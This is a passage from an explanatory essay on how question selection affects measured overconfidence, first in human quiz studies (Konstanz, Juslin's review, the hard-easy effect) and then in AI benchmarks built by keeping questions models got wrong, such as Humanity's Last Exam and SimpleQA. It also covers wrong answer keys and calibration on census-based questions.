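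Research on hindsight offers some indirect support. Dhami and colleagues describe a 1997 study in which the psychologist Anders Winman told people the answer to a question, such as whether Egypt or Bulgaria has the higher life expectancy (it was Bulgaria), and then asked which country they would have chosen without being told. People often claim that they would have known the answer, which is called hindsight bias. If authors favour surprising answers, their questions should produce more of this bias. In Winman's first experiment, 42% of the selected questions produced it, compared with 29% of the random ones. On the selected questions, 14 out of 20 people were more accurate in hindsight than in foresight, compared with 3 out of 20 on the random questions. But people who get more questions wrong also have more room to improve in hindsight, so questions that were hard without being misleading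 might have a similar effect.

### Were the random questions merely easier?

Griffin and Tversky raised the main objection to the Konstanz experiments in 1992. The students had got about 72% of the random city pairs right but only 53% of the quiz questions. Earlier studies had found that people are generally overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, which is called the hard-easy effect. Griffin and Tversky argued that this effect could entirely explain why the students were overconfident on the quiz questions but not on the city pairs, so there was no need to assume that anyone had picked misleading questions.

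Griffin and Tversky also asked people to compare American states by population, voting rate and level of education. Accuracy was 68% on population, 51% on voting and 49% on education, and people were overconfident, although these were not quiz questions picked for surprising answers. Other researchers later used more difficult sets of questions and also found overconfidence. Sieck (2007) takes Griffin and Tversky's result to mean that question selection cannot fully explain overconfidence.

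Juslin and colleagues answered in 2000 with a review of the available studies that used two-option general-knowledge questions and a confidence scale from 50% to 100%. They classified a set of questions as representative if the original researchers explicitly described sampling it at random from a defined population, and as selected otherwise. This gave 95 selected and 35 representative samples, each from a different group of people.

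| | Selected samples | Representative samples |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 95 | 35 |
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence score | +9 points | +1 point |
| Hard samples matched for accuracy | 29 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| Overconfidence score | +10 points | +5 points |

Mean confidence was the same for selected and representative questions, but accuracy was 8 points lower on the selected ones. This is what one would expect if authors had picked questions that look ordinary but have surprising answers. Ignoring the sign, the typical score was 3 points for the representative samples and 10 for the selected ones, so the small average on the representative samples was not the result of large errors in opposite directions cancelling out.

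To address Griffin and Tversky's objection, Juslin and colleagues compared the representative samples with accuracy below 70% to selected samples with the same accuracy, to the nearest percentage point. Overconfidence was 5 points on the representative samples and 10 on the selected ones, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. Accuracy was 65% in both groups, so mean confidence must have been about 70% on the representative questions and 75% on the selected ones. People seem to have noticed some of the difficulty when the questions were drawn at random, but not when an author had chosen them.

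Matching by accuracy may understate the difference between the two types, so the true difference may be larger than 5 points. Representative samples averaged 72% correct, so those that came out at 65% probably include some in which people were unlucky, and bad luck makes people look more overconfident than they are.

The selection formula suggests that even a mild preference for misleading questions would be enough to produce these results. If selection alone had lowered accuracy from 72% to 64%, the odds of a right answer would have fallen from 2.57 to 1.78, a selection ratio of about 1.45. This figure is only an illustration, because the selected and representative questions came from different subjects and no one knows what pool the authors were choosing from.

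An average like this could also hide opposite habits among question authors. Trivia writers might favour famous answers, because players enjoy questions they have some hope of getting right. People who pick whichever name they recognise would then do better on trivia than on random questions, and could look underconfident. If some authors do this while others look for surprising answers, the selection ratio for the second group would be higher than 1.45.

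The review wasn't a randomised comparison. The studies differed in their subjects, participants and methods, and 17 of the 35 representative samples came from the reviewers' own laboratory. Swedish participants were more common in the representative samples and Americans in the selected ones, but Juslin and colleagues found a significant difference between the two kinds of question both among Swedes and among everyone else. They acknowledge that they knew much less about how the selected sets were chosen. Some may have been full of trick questions and others practically random. Such a mixture would tend to make the measured difference smaller than the effect of deliberately picking misleading questions.

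### Why hard sets look overconfident anyway

Griffin and Tversky's objection depends on the hard-easy effect being a real feature of people's judgement. Juslin and colleagues argue that much of the effect comes from how researchers measure confidence, and that three statistical problems can each produce it even when people's thinking is unbiased.

Scale-end effects arise because confidence on a two-option question can't go below 50% or above 100%. Suppose someone guesses on every question and marks the scale a little carelessly, erring upwards as often as downwards. They mark 60% when they err upwards, but 50% when they err downwards, because they can't mark 40%. Their mean confidence is 55% and their accuracy 50%, so they look overconfident. Someone equally careless who knows every answer marks 100% half the time and 90% the other half, and looks underconfident by the same amount.

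Juslin and colleagues estimated from the scatter in their data that such errors alone would produce about 6 points of overconfidence on question sets with 50% accuracy and 6 points of underconfidence on sets with 100% accuracy.

Linear dependency arises because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so when a researcher plots overconfidence against accuracy, any luck in the accuracy score affects both axes. For example, suppose four people are all 75% confident and would all be right 75% of the time in the long run. On one short test, two of them happen to score 80% and the other two 70%. The first two then look underconfident by 5 points, and the other two look overconfident by 5. The plot shows a hard-easy effect even though all four people are perfectly calibrated.

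The third problem, regression, occurs whenever confidence and accuracy are only loosely related. If a researcher looks at the topics on which people did worst, confidence will usually be closer to its average than accuracy is to its own, so people will seem overconfident. Part of this gap is due to chance in the measurements and would disappear on a new test, but the rest would remain because people know less about some topics than they think, and more about others. Juslin and colleagues consider this remaining part a more genuine hard-easy effect. But they doubt that a general tendency to look for confirming evidence can explain it, since that tendency would have to reverse on easy topics.

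They then corrected for scale-end effects and linear dependency, using the 17 representative samples from their own laboratory. For the second correction, they followed a 1999 study by Klayman, Soll and colleagues and split the questions in each sample in two, using one half to measure accuracy and the other to measure overconfidence, so that luck in one half couldn't affect both figures. The table shows how much the overconfidence score rose for every 10-point drop in accuracy.

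| Representative samples | Rise in overconfidence per 10-point drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 35 samples, uncorrected | 5.3 points |
| 17 Uppsala samples, uncorrected | 6.3 points |
| Corrected for scale-end effects | 4.1 points |
| Corrected for linear dependency | 4.2 points |
| Corrected for both | 2.0 points |

After both corrections, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The best estimate was 3 points of overconfidence on question sets with 50% accuracy and 6 points of underconfidence on sets with 100% accuracy. Klayman, Soll and colleagues had also found no significant hard-easy effect across eight topics after splitting the questions.

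These corrections weaken Griffin and Tversky's objection but do not refute it. The margin of error around the final estimate is wide enough to include a rise of nearly 5 points, close to the uncorrected figure for all 35 samples. Juslin and colleagues advise caution because each correction requires assumptions, and errors can build up when corrections are applied in sequence. However, they did not correct for regression, and doing so would probably have reduced the effect further.

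Some perceptual experiments also suggest that difficulty alone needn't cause overconfidence. In 1988, the psychologist Gideon Keren showed people letters for either a short or a long time and asked which letter they had seen. They were right 63.5% of the time after the short exposure and 77.2% after the long one, but their overconfidence was not significantly different from zero in either case. Gigerenzer and colleagues' explanation was that Keren had produced the hard and easy trials in the same way and had not picked either for being misleading.

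Juslin and colleagues conclude that two-option general-knowledge questions provide little or no evidence of a general bias towards overconfidence. They found no study with representative questions, accuracy above 75% and significant overconfidence. But this is a demanding standard, because scale-end effects push people towards underconfidence on easy questions and could hide a moderate amount of real overconfidence.

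### Which population should the questions represent?

The dispute about quiz questions is part of an older controversy. According to Koriat (2018), psychologists have long been divided between those who want experiments to mirror natural conditions and those who prefer to study a phenomenon systematically, regardless of how often its conditions occur in real life. Brunswik, who introduced the idea of representative questions, complained in the 1940s that psychologists had a double standard. Dhami and colleagues recount his objection that researchers sampled people carefully but generalised freely from whatever tasks they had happened to set.

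Even when questions are drawn at random, someone has to decide which population to draw them from. Hoffrage and Hertwig show how much this decision can matter in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*. Hoffrage had asked Austrian students which of two American cities had more inhabitants. Ten students received random pairs from all cities with more than 200,000 people, and another ten received pairs from those with more than 400,000.

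| Population | Mean confidence | Right | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities over 200,000 | 70.7% | 72.3% | −1.6 points |
| Cities over 400,000 | 73.6% | 61.5% | +12.1 points |

Raising the cut-off produced nearly as much overconfidence as the quiz questions had in Konstanz, even though nobody had picked misleading pairs. Each group had only ten students, but another 40 students, for whom the experimenter had arranged the pairs differently, gave similar results. Their overconfidence scores were close to zero for the wider population and between 9 and 10 points for the narrower one.

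The reason seems to be that cues become less reliable when all the cities are large. Austrian students tend to recognise the names of bigger American cities, so it makes sense for them to pick the city they have heard of. When they knew only one of the two names, the familiar city was larger in 77.4% of pairs from the wider set of cities but only 69.3% of pairs from the narrower one. The students became more confident when the cities were larger, perhaps because they had heard of more of them. The football cue in Germany weakened in the same way, from a validity of about 90% among cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants to 65% among those with more than 300,000. Hoffrage and Hertwig, who had also worked on the original theory or its later development, write that the designers of the Konstanz experiments had not known that the validity of cues depends on how large the cities are.

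Neither cut-off is obviously the right one, so anyone who claims that people are calibrated about city sizes has to specify which cities. The choice of population also affects how much we can conclude from the review's average of 1 point. Researchers who expected good calibration could have chosen populations that people know well, and those who expected overconfidence could have chosen obscure ones, as critics might say of voting rates in American states. A researcher with a good sense of what people know can influence the result this way without knowing which individual questions they will miss.

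### Estimates that take the form of a range

The review covers only questions with two options. In another common test, people give a range that they are, for example, 90% sure contains a number, such as the length of a river. If they are calibrated, nine out of ten ranges will contain the true value. Juslin and colleagues report that people were considerably more overconfident with ranges than with two-option questions, both in work by Klayman, Soll and colleagues and in a separate 1999 study from Uppsala.

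Random error can explain much of this difference too. Suppose someone's knowledge would justify a certain 90% range, but they state one that is a little too high or too low. A shift in either direction excludes more true values than it adds. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve, a shift of one standard deviation reduces the share of ranges that contain the truth from 90% to 74%. The Uppsala study attributed most of the extra overconfidence to random variation of this general kind. It also found a modest bias, in which people start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it when setting the ends of the range.

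The word "overconfidence" covers several different errors, and evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the others. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too certain of one's beliefs, which they call overprecision. They give the example of people who are at least 90% sure that they scored below 5 on a ten-question quiz, when 20% of them scored above 5. These people underestimated their scores but were still overconfident, because they were too sure of their low estimates. Moore and Healy criticise researchers for routinely assuming that these errors share the same psychological causes. Better sampling of two-option questions can therefore remove most of the overconfidence on those questions but still leave people's ranges too narrow.

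## What happens when questions are kept because an AI got them wrong?

Someone testing an AI model can check whether a question misleads it by asking the question, whereas a quiz writer has to guess which questions will mislead people. In adversarial filtering, test-makers keep only or mainly the questions that one or more chosen models, called filter models, answer wrongly. They do this mostly because ordinary benchmarks have become too easy for models. Phan and colleagues report that by early 2025, leading models answered over 90% of the questions correctly in MMLU, a popular set of academic exam questions.

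In the simplest version, the test-maker runs the filter model on a pool of questions and throws out every question where the model's answer matches the answer key. People then check some or all of the remaining questions. In another common version, a person writes one question at a time, sees immediately whether the model gets it right, and keeps rewriting the question until the model gets it wrong.

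Humanity's Last Exam used the second version. Contributors' questions were tested on GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and those without an image were also tested on o1-mini and o1-preview. Every model had to get a typed-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to modify the question, for example by changing the number of options. They also offered $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions.

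### The filter model's own score

Suppose a filter model always gives the same answers, so it gets every question in the finished test wrong. Accuracy is then zero in every confidence bin, and the gap in each bin equals the mean confidence there. Averaging the gaps gives

calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |0 − mean confidence in bin| = mean confidence

If a test keeps only the questions a model got wrong, that model's accuracy on the test is 0%. If its mean confidence on those questions is 85%, its calibration error is 85%, whether it got 85% or 20% of the original candidate questions right.

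This effect can be large even for a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose the model answers 300 candidate questions, with 30% confidence on 100 of them, 60% on another 100 and 90% on the rest. It gets 70, 40 and 10 wrong, and the filter keeps those 120 questions. Its mean confidence on them is 45% and its accuracy is zero, so its calibration error rises from zero to 45%. The root-mean-square version, which Phan and colleagues use, rises to 49%.

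The next table gives the results for Humanity's Last Exam at its release in early 2025. All of these models are now old.

| Model | Filter model? | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 88% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% | 82% |
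| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% | 73% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% | 80% |

The filter models got a few questions right because a model's answers vary between attempts. Phan and colleagues chose to keep those questions rather than filter more strictly.

Humanity's Last Exam interprets the calibration errors as a failure by the models to recognise when a question is beyond them. Some of the error must come from keeping only questions that the models got wrong, but probably not all of it. GPT-4o's accuracy and calibration error imply that its mean confidence on the 2,500 questions in the final exam was close to 90%. About 13,000 of the contributors' roughly 70,000 attempts beat the models. If GPT-4o had been 90% confident on all 70,000 and well calibrated, it would have got only about 7,000 wrong. So it was probably overconfident on the attempted questions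 as a whole, assuming it was about as confident on the 13,000 as on the 2,500. But the contributors were experts trying to defeat it, so we can't conclude that it was overconfident on ordinary questions.

The scoring method may also have raised the errors slightly. Phan and colleagues used another model to extract the confidence from each response, with instructions to record 100% if the response didn't contain one.

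Phan and colleagues also describe confident wrong answers on the exam as a sign of hallucination, or making things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that stated 0% confidence on every question would have a calibration error of zero if all its answers were wrong, and 100% if they were all right. At the accuracy levels of early 2025, a model could have scored very well on calibration by stating 5% confidence on every question, even if it couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

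Later models do much better. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, tested eight models from late 2025 and early 2026 on the exam's text questions and reported detailed results for seven. Accuracy ranged from 20% to 40%, and calibration error from 40% to 73%. Average accuracy was 31%, up from 6% for the models in the table above, and average calibration error was 56%, down from 83%. The two changes are almost the same size, so much of the improvement in calibration may come from the models getting more answers right while their confidence stayed high. Stronger models have come out since, and they are probably more accurate still.

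### Weaker and stricter filters

SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions (such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010), used a looser rule. According to Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, a paid trainer wrote each question and then looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. The trainer could keep the question if at least one answer was wrong. A second trainer then answered it independently, and the question stayed in the set only if the two trainers agreed. GPT-4o got 38% of the questions right, far more than on Humanity's Last Exam.

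Even a loose filter can bias a calibration test. Suppose for simplicity that all four answers come from one model, and that it gives the same answer to a question 90% of the time. If that answer is right, all four will be right with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%, so the question has a 34% chance of staying in. If the usual answer is wrong, the question will almost certainly stay in, so the selection ratio is about 3. For a question on which the model gives its usual answer only half the time, the ratio is close to 1. If the model never varies its answer, the filter keeps the question only when the answer is wrong. The bias is therefore worst where the model is most consistent, whereas with the constant selection ratios discussed earlier, it was smallest at the top of the scale.

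Wei and colleagues found that all the models' accuracy was well below the confidence they stated as a percentage. But o1-preview was roughly calibrated when confidence was measured by how often a model gave the same answer across 100 replies to a question. The filter therefore doesn't make every model look overconfident by every method. It may still have contributed to the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, especially for GPT-4o, which is closely related to the filter models.

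*TruthfulQA* allows a comparison between filtered and unfiltered questions by the same authors. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wanted questions that some people would get wrong because of a popular misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck. The researchers tried their first questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them, relying on the sense they had gained of what would mislead a model.

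If authors could predict a model's errors perfectly, the filtered and unfiltered questions would be equally hard for it. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports that two GPT-3 models, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, did significantly better on the unfiltered questions. Keeping the questions that the original model got wrong seems to have produced a harder set for related models than the authors' intuition alone did. The unfiltered questions still aren't representative, because Lin and colleagues wrote them to be misleading. No one can repeat the original filtering, because the version of GPT-3 they used is no longer available.

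TruthfulQA's main test measures whether answers are true, not whether they are calibrated, and it counts "no comment" as true. In 2021 the best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

Knowing how the authors chose the questions could help a model to answer them. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, scored each candidate answer by the ratio

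P(answer | question) ÷ P(answer | "?")

This favours an answer that the question makes much more likely, and penalises one that the model finds likely regardless of the question. Asked which fruit Adam and Eve ate, a model may say an apple, though the Bible doesn't specify the fruit. Choosing the answer with the highest ratio raised the accuracy of older open models on TruthfulQA by up to 24 percentage points. Part of the gain may come from the choice of questions, because TruthfulQA tests popular misconceptions and this method penalises popular answers. But Goel also found gains in several cases on two benchmarks of everyday reasoning, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain all of it.

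In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues used the strictest of these filters to build ImageNet-A, a set of photos for testing programs that recognise objects. They showed ten crops of each photo to two versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and deleted the photo if either version got any crop right or gave the right label more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each type of confusion, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a lynx, at most 15 times. Then they picked clear photos by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photos, 8,925 remained after the classifier test, 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 after the selection by hand.

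ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photos that were kept because a classifier got them wrong. A different classifier, DenseNet-121, got about 2% of them right, compared with roughly 90% of ordinary photos. At 2% accuracy, a model's calibration error is always within 2 points of its mean confidence, so it gives almost no information beyond the mean confidence.

For a companion set, ImageNet-O, the researchers kept 2,000 photos that ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence. The photos show things outside the categories the classifiers were trained on, so any label a classifier gives them is wrong. A classifier that had low confidence on nearly all photos of unfamiliar objects could still look overconfident on this set, because the researchers had kept only the exceptions.

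### When the tested model wasn't the filter

The effect on any other model depends on how much its errors overlap with the filter model's, and on whether it is less confident on the harder questions that remain. Suppose the filter model gets 200 of 1,000 candidate questions wrong, and those 200 become the test. A second model answers 80% of all the candidates correctly and reports 80% confidence on each one. If its errors were independent of the filter model's, it would also get 80% of the test right, and the filter wouldn't affect its calibration.

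Models tend to share errors, however, so suppose the second model is right on only 60% of the test. If its confidence stays at 80%, it exceeds accuracy by 20 points, but there is no gap if confidence falls to 60%. The test includes 120 of the model's 800 right answers and 80 of its 200 wrong ones, which gives a selection ratio of 2.7. Selection is more severe for the filter model, because the test includes none of its right answers.

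Confidence is more likely to fall if the questions are obviously hard, such as those needing a long calculation, than if both models have learned the same false belief from similar training text, because then the question will look easy to both. The results for Humanity's Last Exam are closer to the second case. Its four models from outside the filter averaged 8% accuracy and about 80% calibration error, compared with 5% and 86% for the filter models. The difference is small, and two of the four, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were newer reasoning models that might have done better anyway.

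Wei and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to check whether SimpleQA was hard only for OpenAI's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% of the questions right, so they concluded that the set was probably hard for leading models in general. But Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined only 1%. Of the questions they attempted, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o 38%. Claude may have skipped questions it would have got wrong, or the filter may have hurt GPT-4o more. These figures aren't enough to tell.

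Phang, Chen and colleagues studied this more systematically in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used each of 18 language models in turn to filter four existing datasets, then tested all 18 models on each filtered version. They filtered indirectly, by taking the numbers that a model computes internally for each example, training many simple classifiers on random subsets of this data, and removing the examples that most of these classifiers got right. They repeated this until few such examples remained.

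One of the datasets, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing is right about 33% of the time. Most of the models were right on 80% to 90% of the full set. On the questions left after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Filtering with one model can therefore make a test much harder for nearly all the models.

Filtering also put the filter model at an extra disadvantage. When Phang and colleagues filtered a test with the same base model they were testing, it usually fell several places in the ranking of 18 models. The weakest models were already at the bottom, and no model rose when it was the filter. The order of the other models was also unstable, particularly with strong filters. With the strongest filters on MNLI, all the scores fell within about 10 points, so a few lucky answers could move a model several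 places.

Phang and colleagues found signs of the same penalty in ANLI, a dataset for which people had written questions to defeat particular models. RoBERTa-Large, the filter model for the second and third rounds, scored well below chance on them. Most of the other models scored close to chance, and the largest scored above it. Selecting questions that a model got wrong can push its score below chance, which difficulty alone can't easily explain because random guessing would do better. Phang and colleagues had only two datasets of this kind and drew no firm conclusion from them. They measured accuracy rather than calibration, but any loss of accuracy that isn't matched by lower confidence adds the same amount to a model's overconfidence score.

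### Wrong answer keys pass the filter

The filter also keeps a question with a wrong answer key when the model answers it correctly, because the correct answer is marked wrong. A small share of these errors in the original pool can therefore become a large share of the finished test.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidate questions, or 3%, have a wrong answer key, and the model used to filter them answers 90% of all the questions correctly. It misses 97 of the 970 questions with correct keys. It is also marked wrong on the other 30, unless it makes the same mistake as the key. So 30 of the 127 questions kept, or 24%, have a wrong key. This share rises as the model gets more accurate.

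| Filter model's true accuracy | Real failures on sound keys | Questions with a wrong key | Wrong keys as a share of apparent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 485 | 30 | 6% |
| 90% | 97 | 30 | 24% |
| 99% | 10 | 30 | 76% |

Adding more filter models has a similar effect. Each extra model removes some of the sound questions but rarely removes one with a wrong answer key. The true error rate among the 70,000 attempts for Humanity's Last Exam is unknown, but if 3% had a wrong key, about 2,100 would have passed the filter for that reason alone. They would have made up 16% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers.

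Wrong answer keys are especially damaging to a calibration score because the model's confidence may be justified. If it knows the correct answer and gives it 95% confidence, the test counts this as severe overconfidence.

Phang and colleagues found a related pattern in their filtered sets. Five people had labelled each example in two of the original datasets, and the stronger the filter model, the less these people agreed about the examples that remained. Those examples might have been hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the researchers couldn't tell which. If an example is ambiguous, a model can lose marks for a reasonable answer.

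### Checking the keys

Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam didn't have to verify a contributor's full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. After the release, the organisers invited error reports and recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of the questions. In July 2025 Andrew White of FutureHouse, a research organisation, announced that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

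Phan and colleagues responded with their own final audit of 200 questions, in which experts disagreed with the exam's answer 15.4% of the time, after the question writers had a chance to reply. For a sample from biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%. It would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, which they consider close to FutureHouse's method. They add that some questions draw on a contributor's own laboratory experience, which outsiders can't easily check, and that reviewers sometimes missed an old paper that supported the answer. Expert disagreement therefore doesn't always mean the exam's answer is wrong, but an error rate of even 15% would distort the scores of models that get few questions right.

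Zhai and colleagues, from the Chinese company Alibaba, re-examined all 2,500 questions. Their experts accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so not all 1,143 had wrong answers. In one question, a model checks a draft written by an identical copy of itself, and the test-taker must say what share of the draft the model will accept on average. The original answer was less than 100%, because computer chips introduce small numerical differences. The revised answer is exactly 100%, which is right in theory, though an engineer might defend the original.

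Correcting the exam raised accuracy and lowered calibration error for all seven models in their table of results.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 56% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 40% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 45% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 39% | 55% | 46% |
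| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30% | 38% | 66% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 56% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 29% | 73% | 63% |

On average, accuracy rose and calibration error fell, both by 9 points. Mean confidence on the whole exam hardly changed, so the models looked better calibrated simply because more of their answers counted as right. The effect was much larger on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, where GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63% to 28%.

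After the corrections, every model did better on these changed questions than on the exam as a whole. Grok 4.1, for example, got 43% of them right, compared with 29% overall. We would expect this if many of the questions had passed the original filter because their answers in the key were wrong, rather than because the questions were hard.

But the repair method could also have produced some of this pattern. Zhai and colleagues used models to suggest corrections and to flag questions where the models strongly disagreed with the answer key. Experts made the final decisions, and under the protocol, agreement among models didn't count as proof. Even so, experts may be more likely to accept a plausible answer after seeing it from several models. Any such bias would favour the models, and one of the seven came from Alibaba itself.

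The models' confidence reflected some of the faults in the questions. When questions that were ambiguous or missing information were repaired, mean confidence rose by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model. Confidence could not reflect a wrong answer key in the same way, because a well-worded question contains no sign that its key is wrong.

SimpleQA's answer key had fewer errors to begin with. Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 of its questions to a third trainer, and an automatic grader marked 56 of the trainer's answers as not matching the key. They checked these by hand and attributed 15 to mistakes by the grader and 13 to mistakes by the trainer. The other 28 questions had real problems, such as sources that gave different dates, so Wei and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 3%.

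*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, removing near-duplicates (119 questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded), balancing the topics and checking conflicting sources. Correcting or removing doubtful answers raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 58.4 on a scale that combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over those attempted.

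Haas and colleagues then dropped 73 questions that leading models all got right, to leave room for future improvement, and Gemini's score fell to 55.6. Earlier, when choosing which of several similar questions to keep, they had also preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. The new set therefore has better answer keys but a stronger filter, based on more recent models from three companies. These changes have opposite effects on measured calibration, because better keys mean fewer correct answers are marked wrong, while the new filter keeps more of the questions that models really do get wrong.

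### Programs that search for failures

A person may need hours to write a good question that a model gets wrong, but another model can do it quickly. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, built a system that starts with the target model's results on an existing benchmark. A second model, the profiler, uses the target's reasoning and graded answers to suggest a weakness, then writes new questions to test for it. The system keeps the questions that the target gets wrong, removes those too similar to one another, and groups the rest into descriptions of typical failures. It found, for example, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet linked quantum computing too closely with artificial general intelligence, and that o3-mini tended to accept false claims that a prompt kept repeating.

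If a tester used the surviving questions to measure calibration, the target's accuracy would be near zero because, as with any other filter model, questions were kept when it got them wrong. Brown and colleagues write that "it is not obvious how to interpret scores from adaptive evaluations", so they present descriptions of the failures as their main result.

Their forecasting experiments measured whether a model's probabilities for related events contradicted one another, which doesn't require knowing what happened. GPT-4o had an inconsistency score of 0.33 when Llama 3.1 70B wrote the questions and 0.62 when DeepSeek-R1 did. GPT-4o was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how good the model writing the questions was at finding its weak points. This is one reason for caution, since a score from such a search depends on the model writing the questions as well as the model being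 tested.

Questions written to make a strong model fail generally made weaker models fail too, except for forecasting questions aimed at o1-mini. A developer could therefore use one model's failures to look for faults in another, but these shared errors are a problem for anyone who reuses the questions as a neutral test.

### What filtered questions are good for

Hard questions keep a benchmark informative. If a model gets 98% of 1,000 ordinary questions right, a tester has only 20 errors to study, and two good models may differ by only a few answers. Filtering produces hundreds of errors with much less work. It can also reveal faults that are hard to find with ordinary questions. Hendrycks and colleagues looked through photos that had fooled ResNet-50 and found that classifiers often associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. People could still recognise about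 90% of the photos in ImageNet-A, so most of the errors were real failures to recognise what was in the photo.

A confident error is still an error when the question was kept because models got it wrong. If a chemist asks a model a question like those in Humanity's Last Exam and gets a wrong answer with 95% confidence, the chemist may waste a week in the laboratory. Phan and colleagues argue that a model that does so badly on these questions ought to recognise its uncertainty, which is reasonable when a question is visibly difficult. But the exam can't show how often users will meet such errors, because its makers removed the questions that the models got right. A calibration error of 89% on the exam doesn't mean that a model's confident answers are usually wrong in everyday use.

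Filtered sets are better suited to comparing models that were not used in the filtering and have similar accuracy. Zhai and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each got about 40% of the original questions right, but their calibration errors were 56% and 40%. After the corrections, their accuracy was still almost equal and the gap in calibration error was 17 points. Neither model existed when contributors wrote the questions, although the filter included older models from both companies. The selection of questions is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have been less confident overall, or its confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. If it was only less confident overall, it could be underconfident on easier questions.

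## Are AI models still overconfident on questions not chosen to defeat them?

Many models are still overconfident on questions that nobody picked for their answers, but some are well calibrated and a few are underconfident. The result depends heavily on how the developer trained the model and how the tester asks for its confidence. These questions give better evidence of whether models are overconfident in general than benchmarks filtered on models' mistakes, like Humanity's Last Exam, which can't settle the question.

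### Questions drawn from public records

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, came closest to random sampling. They drew 160,000 people at random from US census survey records for 2018. For each person, they gave a model ten facts, such as age, sex and place of birth, and asked whether the person's income was above or below $50,000. The researchers had every answer on file but didn't use the answers to choose people, so a badly paid lawyer was as likely to be included as a well-paid one.

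Ten facts about a person don't determine their income, so even the best possible forecaster would be unsure about many people. On an ordinary exam, a model that knows every answer can be calibrated by always being certain. Good calibration was still possible on the census questions, because a conventional statistical program trained on 1.5 million other records was 82% accurate, with a calibration error close to zero.

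The 17 language models included eight pairs, each with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a version that the developer had trained further to follow instructions. Public chatbots have normally had this further training, known as post-training. Cruz and colleagues first offered two lettered answers and calculated confidence from the probabilities of the two letters. By this method, the base version of Meta's Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 points and the instruction-tuned version was overconfident by 22. Both were right about 70% of the time, so mean confidence must have risen from about 63% to 91% after post-training.

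The other pairs differed in much the same way. Base models put almost everyone's chance of a high income near 50%, while tuned models often put it near 0% or 100%.

Random sampling didn't remove this overconfidence, but most of it disappeared when the researchers asked the tuned models to give the probability as a number. Calibration error fell for eight of the nine tuned models, and for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini it fell from 24% to 5%. The questions covered only incomes, but tuning also tended to worsen calibration on four other census tasks when the models gave lettered answers.

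Michael and colleagues built one of their six question sets, LifeEval, from official US life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The 808 questions cover the combinations systematically, so the researchers could not pick surprising cases. They also scored each guess by its exact probability in the tables, which removes luck from the result.

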